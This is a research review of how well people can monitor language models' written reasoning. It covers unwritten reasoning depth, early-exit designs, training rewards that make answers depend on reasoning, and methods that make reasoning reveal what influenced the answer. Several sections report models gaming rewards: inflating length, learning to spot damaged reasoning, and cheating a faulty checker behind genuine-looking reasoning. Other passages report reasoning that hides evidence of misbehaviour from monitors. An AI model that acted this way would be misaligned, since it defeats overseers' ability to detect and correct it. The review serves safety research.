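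Developers can calculate a model's depth before training it, so depth is useful for deciding what to build. But depth only limits how much a model could work out without writing, and training determines how much of that it achieves. The Redwood researchers describe training a model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps, which increases how much it works out without writing but leaves its depth unchanged.

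### The boundary moves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. AISI measured, among other things, how well models solve problems without writing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models that AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes or less. Problems that take the student 20 minutes would therefore have forced all of those earlier models to write, but not Astra.

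Minutes of human work don't translate directly into sequential steps, because a model may recall a result that a student has to derive, or try many approaches in parallel. Astra's depth has probably grown much less than its score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has put it within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and the Redwood researchers think it plausible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models. Some press reports describe Astra as a looped transformer.

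*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The Redwood researchers say the cause is unclear, but that greater depth may have contributed.

Architecture explains only part of the general trend. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Some architecture changes also improved unwritten reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*,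 collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in their models.

Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, so a developer who wanted to stop unwritten reasoning from improving would have to give up much of the benefit of better pretraining. OpenAI had suggested capping perplexity as a way to pace AI development. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that, among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore roughly halve the speed of progress if the estimate carries over to closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain. Developers could also still increase unwritten reasoning under the cap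 by changing the architecture.

### Using a smaller model that writes more

A developer can lower the limit on how much a model can work out without writing, rather than try to keep it where it is, by using a smaller model and letting it reason at greater length. Lanham and colleagues' result gives some support for this approach, since their 13-billion-parameter model usually depended on its reasoning more than the larger one did.

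In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers examined the trade-off between using a larger model and having a smaller one reason for longer. They had GPT-5 Thinking read other models' reasoning and look for properties of their behaviour, such as cheating on tests. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of cases with the property that it caught by the share of cases without it that it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model reasoning at high effort can match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but uses more computation overall.

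A smaller model can use more computation overall if it writes more. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model a quarter of the size uses about the same computation if it writes four times as many tokens, and about 50% more if it writes six times as many. The user also waits longer.

Making a model smaller reduces its opaque serial depth much less than its parameter count. Gemma 3 1B has about a twenty-seventh of the parameters of the 27B version, but its bound on opaque serial depth is 39% as high. The smaller model probably also does less with each layer, but the depth figures alone aren't enough to conclude that much more of the work would move into the text. OpenAI's score also doesn't measure causal necessity.

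Training is another drawback of small models. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a project write-up from a mentorship programme, argues that bringing a small model up to a larger one's level takes far more computation than training the larger one, because reinforcement learning scales worse than pretraining. One possible reason is that some operations, such as recalling a fact, take little computation within a pass and gain little from extra writing. The project therefore aims for a model that can still use all its layers on a token that needs them, but otherwise stops early.

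### Stopping before the last layer

When the next word is obvious, a model often has layers left over that it can use to prepare for later words, and none of that preparation appears in the text. The early-exit design is meant to remove this spare computation so that the model has to write its intermediate results.

The researchers add a small unit at every fifth layer that outputs the probability that the model stops there. If the first unit outputs 0.2 and the second 0.5, the model has a 20% chance of stopping at the first, a 40% chance of stopping at the second (0.8 × 0.5), and a 40% chance of continuing past both. When it stops, that token's activations pass unchanged through the later layers, and the model uses them to pick the next token.

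In the first of two training stages, the model learns to reproduce the original model's text and to stop at layers whose predictions already match the final layer's. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, penalises the average number of layers used, and keeps the model's choice of words close to the original's. A developer can set how heavily to penalise layer use and can shift the stopping probabilities after training, for instance to require more writing in high-stakes uses.

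So far the researchers have published results only for the first stage. They tested a 28-layer DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 school mathematics problems, and GPT-5 graded the coherence of the text out of 10. Lower settings make the model stop sooner.

| Setting | Tokens that stopped early | Average layers skipped per token | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% | 6.3 | 1.1 |
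| 0.5 | 49% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 47% | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 43% | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 37% | 1.3 | 8.5 |
| Original model | 0% | 0 | 8.9 |

At setting 1, which the researchers chose, nearly half the tokens stopped early, but these skipped only about four of the 28 layers, so most of the room for hidden work remained. The one setting that removed a substantial part of that room also ruined the text. The researchers hope early stopping will also save computation, but setting 1 saves 6.4% per token, so reasoning that grew by more than about 7% would cancel the saving.

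These results can't show whether the model moved any reasoning into its text, because the first stage trains it to reproduce the text the original model would have written. Only the second stage encourages it to write more. The researchers warn that the model might then write filler that resembles reasoning and gives it more computing time. They plan to replace tokens in the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

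A penalty on average depth also doesn't lower the maximum depth, since any single token can still use all 28 layers. The Redwood researchers consider the maximum the most important figure to track. A model could stop early on hundreds of easy words and use its full depth on the few where it works out the answer. Preventing this would take a hard limit on layers for every token, which would have the same drawbacks as a shallower model.

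## Penalising answers that ignore changes in the reasoning

Developers can also change what training rewards, without changing the architecture or the prompt. The most direct way is to damage a model's reasoning during training and penalise the model when its answer stays the same. The methods of damage, such as corruption, truncation and shuffling, come from tests of whether answers depend on the reasoning. However, a model trained on a test can learn to pass it without coming to depend on its reasoning.

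### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model writes reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards it based only on whether the answer is correct. Training then makes the model more likely to write whatever reasoning came before correct answers.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, go further, stating that such training lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while maintaining accuracy. They take the figure from *RFEval*, the benchmark that inserts misleading reasoning. *RFEval* compared published versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. MiMo's faithfulness score was 60.1% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, and fell to 46.3% after subsequent reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's score fell from 61.4% to 50.9%.

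The benchmark's score measures more than dependence. To count as faithful, a model's reasoning and answer must agree when nobody has tampered with them, they must still agree after the insertion unless the model explains the change, and the insertion must change the model's conclusion. Only the third condition tests whether reasoning affects the answer, and most failures across the benchmark came from the second. A model that openly identifies the planted flaw and returns to its original answer also fails the third condition, so training models to check their work could lower the score. After reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage, MiMo scored 58.7%, close to the base model's 59.3%. The finding is therefore narrower than the citation suggests. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered a combined score that includes dependence.

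Basu and Chakraborty's own measurements suggest the opposite. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On school mathematics, this changed the answer 88% of the time for o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and 9% of the time for GPT-5.4. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning is the strongest predictor, in their sample, of how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning. But they class only three models as trained this way, and two of those are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model, without reinforcement learning. The o4-mini result also looks odd, because when given only one sentence of its reasoning about whether a review was positive or negative, the model repeated its original answer just 1.6% of the time, although guessing would have matched about half. Some of the answers counted as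 changed may have been unusable.

Comparing a model before and after training on many tasks gives better evidence. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the answer. They truncated the reasoning to measure how much the answer depended on it. This dependence fell on 19 tasks and ended close to zero on 18.

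They then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where, by the end of training, the first model's reasoning neither affected the answer nor helped a reader work it out, the two versions finished within about 5 points of each other on average. On the remaining tasks, the version that reasoned finished 18 points ahead. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to encourage the model to depend on its reasoning where writing it out helps earn more reward, and to neither encourage nor discourage this elsewhere.

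### The loss, with an example

Most of the methods for penalising indifference follow the same steps. The model writes reasoning T for question X and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. A program or a second model edits T to give T′. The first model then reads the question with T′ and assigns probabilities again. The loss is

loss = −ln p(y\* | X, T) − λ · KL( p(· | X, T) ‖ p(· | X, T′) ),

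where y\* is the correct answer. The first term is the usual cost of giving the right answer a low probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Because training minimises the loss, the minus sign rewards the model for changing its mind. The setting λ determines how much that matters compared with accuracy.

Suppose the correct working is "20 − 8 = 12" and the edit swaps the minus for a plus. With the intact reasoning, a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to 12, 0.05 to 28, and 0.05 to all other answers combined. The table shows three ways it might respond to the edit, using invented probabilities and λ = 0.5.

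| Response to the edit | 12 | 28 | Other | KL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Follows it | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.84 | −0.81 |
| Becomes confused | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.84 | −0.81 |

The loss separates the model that ignores the edit from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish the model that follows the edit from the one that is confused by it. It rewards any move away from 12 without limit, so the model can always improve its score by giving 12 even less probability.

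This problem goes away if the penalty uses the answer that the edited reasoning supports. If the second term is −ln p(28 | X, T′) instead, it is 0.16 for the model that follows the edit and 3.00 for the confused one. Someone has to work out which answer the edited reasoning supports, though, and that is easy for a sum but harder for an argument.

### Training on reasoning that leads elsewhere

The oldest of these methods, FRODO, uses the version with a named answer. Paul and colleagues developed it in 2024 alongside the mediation analysis that used Poseidon and Vulcan. One small model writes the reasoning, and another answers from the question and that reasoning. For each training question, a larger model supplies correct reasoning and reasoning that leads to a different answer.

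The answering model must learn to give the right answer after correct reasoning and the alternative answer after the alternative reasoning. It must also learn to score the right answer higher after the correct reasoning than after the alternative, by a fixed margin.

To measure how much answers depended on the reasoning, the researchers replaced the reasoning with a counterfactual version written by GPT-4 and recorded the drop in accuracy. They compared FRODO with ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning, using a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, accuracy dropped by 32.2 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9 with FRODO. When FRODO was used without the term for the alternative answer, the drop was 34.6 points. The difference between the two methods was smaller on QuaRel, which asks about relationships such as the one between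 friction and speed. There, accuracy dropped by 29.2 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 31.2 with FRODO.

Accuracy also rose, from 65.1% to 82.1% on StrategyQA and from 84.2% to 93.5% on QuaRel. This may explain some of the rise in measured dependence, because a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. FRODO shows that a penalty needn't reduce accuracy in small models, but the gain in dependence is modest.

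### Swapping an operator

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, report much larger gains. They called their method counterfactual sensitivity regularization, and have since renamed the paper *Causal Consistency Regularization*. The method uses the KL loss above. A second model proposes small edits to the reasoning, such as turning a plus into a minus, and chooses those that should change the answer most. A checker confirms that the original reasoning is valid and the edited version is not. Examples that fail either check carry no penalty. These steps add about 9% overhead to training.

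The measure is the share of correctly answered questions on which a logical edit changes the answer. The table compares the method with standard fine-tuning. The experiments used Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-class models.

| Task | Answers changed by an edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% → 85.1% | 81.3% → 80.5% |
| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 25.1% → 84.6% | 78.1% → 77.2% |
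| Logical deduction (ProofWriter) | 19.8% → 82.3% | 76.8% → 76.1% |

Sensitivity rose by about 60 points while accuracy fell by less than one point, by far the best tradeoff reported for any of these methods. In one example, a standard model kept the answer 12 after the edit, while the trained model changed its answer to 28, so at least some of the changes follow the edited text. But the percentages, like the loss, don't distinguish these changes from changes to a wrong answer that the edited reasoning doesn't support.

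### Dropping or cutting steps

Deleting text is simpler than editing it, because nobody has to decide what a plausible error looks like. In Contrastive Step Reinforcement, Basu and Chakraborty delete one reasoning step at random, reward the model if its answer changes, and penalise it if the answer stays the same.

They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 200 mathematics problems. They report only the average reward during training, which was −0.14 with the new method and −0.34 with a reward based on correct answers alone. The new method adds bonuses and penalties to the reward, so the two averages may not measure the same thing, and neither measures accuracy or how much the answers depend on the reasoning.

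A second version adds a supposed safety guarantee. It tracks the KL divergence between the model's answers with and without the dropped step, and intervenes if this falls below −0.05. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the guarantee can never take effect. The researchers measured a divergence of 0.0000035 during training, so by this measure the answers hardly depended on individual steps. For a model that is 90% sure of its answer, that value corresponds to a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point when the step is removed.

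Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested truncation as a reward more thoroughly. They cut the reasoning at ten points, compared the probability of the final answer at each cut with its probability after the full reasoning, and added the average difference to the reward for a correct answer. The answers depended more on the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. They also tried rewarding sufficiency. A program removes the stated answer from the reasoning, a second model answers from what remains, once with the question and once without it, and the first model earns the reward if the two answers match.

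The researchers also increased dependence without using a penalty. On eight tasks where dependence had been close to zero, they first fine-tuned the model on a few worked examples from a stronger model, o3-mini, that left out the final answers. With 64 examples followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, their dependence score reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy was also higher. The model's answers may have depended so little on its reasoning in these tasks partly because it couldn't write useful reasoning.

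### How models game these rewards

A later comparison was much less favourable to truncation. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on a logic task and a number puzzle, with a different dependence reward in each run, then tested it on five new kinds of puzzle. With the earlier paper's truncation reward, accuracy on the new puzzles was 34.2%, compared with 41.8% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The gap was only 2 points on the training tasks, so testing on those alone would have missed most of the damage.

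With that reward, the reasoning averaged 316 tokens, against 1,890 with the ordinary reward. A judge model rated only 31% of its steps as informative, down from 52%. The researchers' explanation is that if the reasoning contains little useful information, the final answer is partly a guess. A guess is likely to change wherever the text stops, so the model earns the reward by making its answer less stable.

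When a model was instead rewarded for being misled by planted errors, its accuracy on the new puzzles held up, at 43.0%, but the share of responses in which it corrected itself fell from 18% to 12%. In a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. A model that rechecks its work would recover from the planted error, keep its answer and lose the reward.

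### Reordering steps while keeping their content

Yu, Chen and colleagues propose shuffling instead, because it leaves the content of every step intact. Their method, also called CRoS, treats each line of the reasoning as a step and produces two shuffled versions. The score of a response is

F = ℓ(original order) − the average of ℓ(shuffled order),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's own answer. If ℓ is −0.1 with the lines in order and −0.9 and −0.5 in the two shuffled versions, F is 0.6. Training ranks the correct responses to each question by F and spreads their bonuses evenly from −1 to +1, multiplied by a constant. Wrong answers earn no bonus.

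Accuracy on the new puzzles rose to 46.8%, the highest of any reward in the comparison, and the reasoning stayed long. The sufficiency reward came second by 15 problems out of 500, so the ranking is less certain than the improvement over the ordinary reward.

It is harder to tell whether the model's answers came to depend more on its reasoning. A frozen copy of the original model, not the model in training, calculates F. The reward therefore favours text whose order matters to the frozen copy, and the trained model could write such text without using it to reach its answers. The main results cover accuracy, reasoning quality and whether the model admits following hints, none of which measures dependence directly.

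The researchers also argue that shuffling is less sensitive to stray content. They inserted a sentence that gave away the answer and varied its position in the reasoning. The truncation score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the planted-error score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the shuffling score only from 0.07 to 0.12. Relative to its size, though, the shuffling score varied slightly more than the planted-error score.

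This reward may be less useful for models that reason at greater length, because their answers may change little when their reasoning is altered. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems, accuracy barely fell. If every response to a question scores close to zero, the ranking still gives one of them +1 and another −1, so the model would be training largely on noise.

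### Measuring sensitivity without editing the text

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, use gradients instead of edits. Their method, CE-PO, measures how much the answer's log-probability would change if the numbers representing each reasoning token changed slightly. It calculates such sensitivities for three links: from the question to the reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from the question directly to the answer. The reward combines the three resulting scores with a measure of how closely the answer resembles the reference answer.

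In an early version, longer responses raised the scores, so the model's responses grew until they reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. The researchers then shuffled the tokens of the source text and calculated the sensitivities again. Any sensitivity that remains after shuffling reflects length or formatting, so they subtract it. With this correction, the responses stopped growing.

Five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters scored 2.4 to 6.5 points higher, on average over four test sets, than with the same training but no sensitivity scores. It is hard to attribute these gains to answers depending more on the reasoning, because each CE-PO score is the share of the total sensitivity that lies in its single strongest direction. If every sensitivity became a thousand times smaller, the score would stay the same, so a model whose answer barely responds to its reasoning can still get a good sensitivity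 score.

One of the three links that CE-PO rewards runs directly from the question to the answer. When the researchers removed this link, the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 50.7% to 27.8% as the model again began to game the length of its responses. CE-PO may improve reasoning, but it isn't a way to make the answer depend on the visible reasoning.

Of the five methods, only FRODO and causal consistency regularization come with a direct measurement of increased dependence:

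| Method and model | Change to the reasoning | Dependence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRODO, T5 3B, on StrategyQA | Reasoning for another answer | Accuracy drop of 32.2 → 39.9 points | 65.1% → 82.1% |
| Causal consistency regularization, on GSM8K | Swapped operator | 22.4% → 85.1% of answers change | 81.3% → 80.5% |
| Contrastive Step Reinforcement, DeepSeek 1.5B | Dropped step | KL of 0.0000035 during training | No figure |
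| CRoS, Gemma 3 4B, on new puzzles | Reordered lines | No direct measure | 41.8% → 46.8% |
| CE-PO, Llama 3 8B, four test sets | None (gradients) | No direct measure | 43.8% → 49.4% |

### Rewarding information about the answer

Without editing the reasoning, Anwar and colleagues reward the mutual information I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the reasoning Z reveals about the output O beyond what the prompt X already reveals.

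Training needs an estimate for each response. The model answers the same prompt 16 times, and the estimate for response i is

ln p(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − ln( the average of p(oᵢ | zₖ, x) over all 16 pieces of reasoning ).

The estimate is high when an output is likely after its own reasoning and unlikely after the reasoning from the other responses. For example, suppose there are four responses instead of 16, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three. The average of the four probabilities is 0.3, so the estimate is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. The researchers divide the estimate by the length of the output, so that the model can't raise it by writing longer answers, and cap the reward.

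They tested the mutual-information reward in settings where a model can score well by cheating. In one, Qwen 7B solved hard mathematics problems, and a faulty checker accepted any negative number as correct. A second model read the reasoning for signs of cheating, and its verdict counted towards Qwen's reward. Qwen learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a negative answer anyway. Adding the mutual-information reward reduced this cheating and made the reasoning more transparent. Reasoning that looks genuine but is unrelated to the answer carries little information about it, so the mutual-information reward should discourage this kind of cheating.

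This quantity is an imperfect test of dependence, because it can be zero even when the answer depends completely on the text. For example, a model might be able to add fifteen numbers only by writing out running totals, and always reach 761. Its 16 attempts may group the numbers differently, but the model gives 761 a probability of 0.99 after each one. The average is also 0.99, so the estimate is ln 1, which is zero. Deleting the working would make the answer wrong, but someone who already knows that the model always answers 761 to this prompt learns nothing about the answer by reading the working.

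The mutual information I(O; Z | X) can't exceed the uncertainty about the output given the prompt. On a question with one right answer, it is above zero only if the model sometimes answers wrongly, so the reward shrinks as the model becomes more reliable. Anwar and colleagues state that the quantity must be positive whenever a task needs written reasoning, but this is true only if the model's answers to the same prompt vary.

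A value of zero makes sense for monitoring in this case, because the ideal monitor has unlimited computing power. It could add the fifteen numbers itself and would gain nothing from the reasoning. An intervention is more informative about dependence, because corrupting a running total shows that the model needed that total.

The researchers note that the quantity can also be high even if the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, for example when the reasoning is post-hoc or contains a copy of the answer. They didn't observe copying in their experiments, and suggest that models naturally use reasoning to work through problems and haven't settled on an output when they begin to write.

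### Reacting to damage instead of reasoning

A model can satisfy the KL loss without deriving its answer from its reasoning. It can work out 12 directly from the question, check the reasoning for signs of damage, and change the answer if it finds any. In use, the reasoning is normally intact, so the answer still comes directly from the question.

Causal consistency regularization makes this possible because it applies the penalty only when the checker finds the edited reasoning invalid. The penalty therefore covers only edits that a checker can detect, and a line such as "20 + 8 = 12" is obviously wrong. Akter and colleagues looked for such gaming. When training always used the same kinds of swap, 71.3% of answers changed on GSM8K, and they judged that model easy to fool. The figure rose to 82.1% with a more varied set of swaps and to 85.1% with edits chosen by the second model.

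They also tested kinds of edit not used in training, and between 64% and 76% of answers changed. This is well below the 85% for the training edits, so part of the effect was specific to those edits. But it is far above the 22% for standard fine-tuning, so the model had also learned something more general than a reaction to swapped signs. It is less clear whether the model had learned to reason from the text, because a model that detects many kinds of error would also pass this test.

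An edit that leaves no damage can distinguish a model that reasons from the text from one that only detects damage. If someone changes "20 − 8 = 12" to "21 − 8 = 13" and adjusts the later lines to match, the first model should answer 13, while the second would find no damage and answer 12. A model might also detect the mismatch with the 20 in the question, so the test should let it point this out before answering. FRODO trains on coherent alternatives like this, which makes it less likely to teach a model only to detect damage, but Paul and colleagues tested dependence only with the same kind of alternative.

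Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that rewarding dependence under truncation generally raised sufficiency, and that rewarding sufficiency generally raised dependence under truncation. A model could raise sufficiency by restating the question in its reasoning, so they removed any paraphrase of the question before testing, and the gains persisted. By contrast, when Basu and Chakraborty tried the KL loss with dropped steps instead of swapped operators, the average reward was exactly the same as with training on correct answers alone. Their trial was too small to show whether the loss works only with particular edits.

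Yu, Chen and colleagues also checked a less direct effect, whether models admit that a hint changed their answer. The model trained with the ordinary reward did so in 18.8% of cases. Training on planted errors lowered this to 16.1% and training on truncation to 10.7%, while training on shuffling raised it to 34.0%. If the planted-error and truncation rewards had made models reason more openly in their text, we would have expected more admissions.

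A model that depends on its reasoning in the intended way can still be brittle. The clearest evidence is the loss in self-correction under the planted-error reward. Akter and colleagues propose a check in the opposite direction, the share of correct answers that stay correct when the reasoning is paraphrased, but their main comparison ranks methods only by accuracy and sensitivity. Paraphrasing also doesn't introduce an error, so a fuller check would be to plant a harmless one, such as a miscopied number that later steps don't use, and count how often the answer changes.

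Models that follow their reasoning more closely may also follow other people's suggestions more closely. In the *CRoS* experiments, the original model deferred to hints 10.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% with the ordinary reward and 21.8% with the shuffling reward. The shuffling reward also made the model less likely to decline unanswerable questions. On one set, it declined 4.0% of the time, down from 11.3% for the original model. The researchers suspect that the model writes an answer in its reasoning when it should decline, and then relies on that answer.

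Basu and Chakraborty saw a similar association across 11 existing models, but it was weak enough to have arisen by chance. Phi-4-reasoning, one of the models that depended most on its reasoning, followed suggestions 8% of the time, compared with 22% for a DeepSeek-R1 model that depended on its reasoning somewhat less.

Even with a penalty that avoids these problems, the model can still answer directly from the question, because it can see the question when it answers. *CASE* (2026) combines training with enforcement at inference time, and aims both to strengthen the reasoning's effect on the answer and to weaken the shortcut from the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness by whether information relevant to the answer passes through the reasoning, and reports that training for this made a model's use of shortcuts easier to see in its text. A designer could also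 train with a penalty and then hide the question when the model answers. The penalty would train the model to use its reasoning, and hiding the question would stop it from falling back on the question instead.

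## Rewarding reasoning that reveals what drove the answer

Penalties for ignoring damaged reasoning are meant to change how a model reaches its answer. Other training methods reward reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model will do, however it reached its answer. The aim is to make the model reveal what drove its answer, as with the steering vectors that make a model mention a cue, but training does this by changing the model's weights.

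Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours B, and the model answers B. If its reasoning ends with "I would have chosen A, but I defer to the professor", a reader can predict that the model would answer A without the professor's opinion. The prediction is just as accurate if the model chose B while reading the prompt and added the sentence afterwards.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts turned this kind of prediction into a training signal. Their method starts with pairs of two-option questions. In the cue version, the questions are identical except that one contains a cue. In the generic version, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least". They keep a generic pair only if the model in training and the model that will predict its answers disagree about the new question, so the predictor can't succeed just by giving its own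 answer.

The model in training answers both the original question and its partner. The predictor, called the simulator, then reads the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts how the model answered the partner question. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning. Comparing the two predictions shows whether the reasoning helped the simulator, misled it or made no difference.

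When reasoning fails the simulator's test, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it. In the cue version, the copy is told to state explicitly that the cue influenced the answer. The simulator tests each rewrite, and the copy gets up to ten attempts. If 80% of the reasoning passes at first and rewriting fixes 90% of the rest, 98% of the questions will have a passing example to train on.

Training then minimises a loss with two parts. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm stable, it is

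loss = −w · ln p(good example) − 0.4 · w · ln(1 − p(bad example)),

where each example consists of reasoning and an answer. The first part makes the model more likely to write reasoning that passed, and the second makes it less likely to write reasoning that failed. The weight w is 5 when the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, or from right to wrong. The researchers also mix in the model's own responses to the partner questions, to keep its answers to those stable. They run up to six rounds, with new responses each time.

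### What the training changed

Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points in monitor accuracy on cues. This accuracy is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies as influenced and the share of uninfluenced answers that it identifies as uninfluenced. A simulator that correctly identifies 25% of the influenced answers and all of the uninfluenced ones scores 50%.

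The 35-point gain was for gpt-oss-120b on the MMLU exam questions. On four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator identified 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Predictions made without the reasoning hardly improved, so the gain came from what the model wrote. The training also carried over to cues the model had not seen and, in a smaller model, to other sets of questions.

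In one example, the question asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a comment in the prompt marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model only stated that this option was correct. After training, it worked out that the pull would double, remarked that the comment "seems wrong physically", and chose the marked option anyway. The later text is much more useful to a monitor. But the model may never have done this working before training, even silently, so training may have changed how it reached its answer as well as what it reported.

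Generic questions gained only about 2 points. On SNLI and one of the ethics sets, reasoning became more useful to the simulator, and its advantage over predictions from the answer alone rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On the other ethics set and the legal questions, the gain came because the model's answers became easier to predict. There was no gain on MMLU.

In a further experiment, Hase and Potts moved the cue into the partner question, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it. The model ended up guessing which of the six cues to discuss. This kind of training seems to work when the influence is in the model's prompt, and much less well when the model has to anticipate what a reader will want to know. Training on cues also didn't carry over to generic questions.

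The method also largely failed on cues against an option, such as a comment that reads "# INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". For Qwen3-235B, the score on these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score on ordinary cues rose from 34% to 72%. The cues against an option were nearly as strong as ordinary ones, changing 18% of answers compared with 22%. The model learned its training examples perfectly but didn't generalise from them, perhaps because language models handle negation poorly. A monitor would still miss many cases where the prompt steered the model away from an answer.

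Training usually lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, even though it included no reward for correct answers. Training gpt-oss-120b on school science changed its accuracy on harder science and engineering questions from 90.2% to 90.1%.

Two other approaches did worse. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its score by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Reinforcement learning against the same simulator, without rewriting, took more than ten hours to reach a level that rewriting reached in two. It levelled off at about 67% on unseen cues, compared with 81% for rewriting. It also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187.

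### Verbalization fine-tuning

Turpin and colleagues had introduced a simpler method, verbalization fine-tuning, in 2025. As Hase and Potts describe it, a judge model picks out reasoning that doesn't reveal a cue's influence, a language model rewrites the reasoning to state that influence, and the model in training learns to imitate the rewritten version. The method uses no simulator and no loss on bad examples.

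Hase and Potts compared their own method with verbalization fine-tuning on MMLU, using gpt-oss-120b. Their method raised the score by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. Their method was better both at exposing real influences and at avoiding false claims of influence. The false claims may explain part of the gap, because training that only adds admissions does not teach a model to omit them when the cue made no difference. However, Hase and Potts tested only one model on one dataset, and they developed the winning method themselves.

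### How often a monitor catches a real influence

If a model chooses B after seeing a cue, such as a professor recommending B, it might have chosen B anyway. Counting every such answer as influenced by the cue makes it hard to know how well a monitor works. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines *causal recall* as the share of cue-caused answers that the monitor flags.

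Suppose a model gives the cued answer 50 times in 100 with the cue and 20 times in 100 without it, and the monitor flags 30 of the 50. At least 30 of the 50 answers must be due to the cue. If the 30 flags fall on exactly those answers, causal recall is 100%. But 20 of the flags might fall on answers that the model would have given anyway, and the monitor would then have caught only 10 of the 30, or 33%. In general, let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the cued answer with and without the cue, c = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, and d the share of cued answers that the monitor flags. Then

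max(0, (d + c − 1)/c) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, d/c).

The two limits are equal when the model never gives the cued answer without the cue. Otherwise, a gap may remain even with unlimited data because, as with the probability of necessity and sufficiency, separate runs don't show which answers would have changed. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* uses the upper limit as its measure of sensitivity in tests of this kind, which can make a monitor look better than it is. OpenAI researchers published equivalent limits in October 2026.

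Fu and colleagues then trained three models on 3,810 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair adds to the other a piece of evidence, a suggested answer, or pressure to deceive or to answer wrongly on purpose. In two of their three training methods, a frozen copy of the model receives private instructions to explain what part the addition played, including when the copy rejected or ignored it. The model in training learns either from the copy's responses or from the copy's token-by-token predictions on responses that the model in training wrote.

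The third method is reinforcement learning. A judge model checks in one call whether the answer matches the target, the response that the addition pushes towards. In a separate call, it checks whether the reasoning cites the addition as a reason and commits to the target.

| | Reasoning cites the addition and commits to the target | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the target | +4 | −2 |
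| Answer doesn't match | −2 | 0 |

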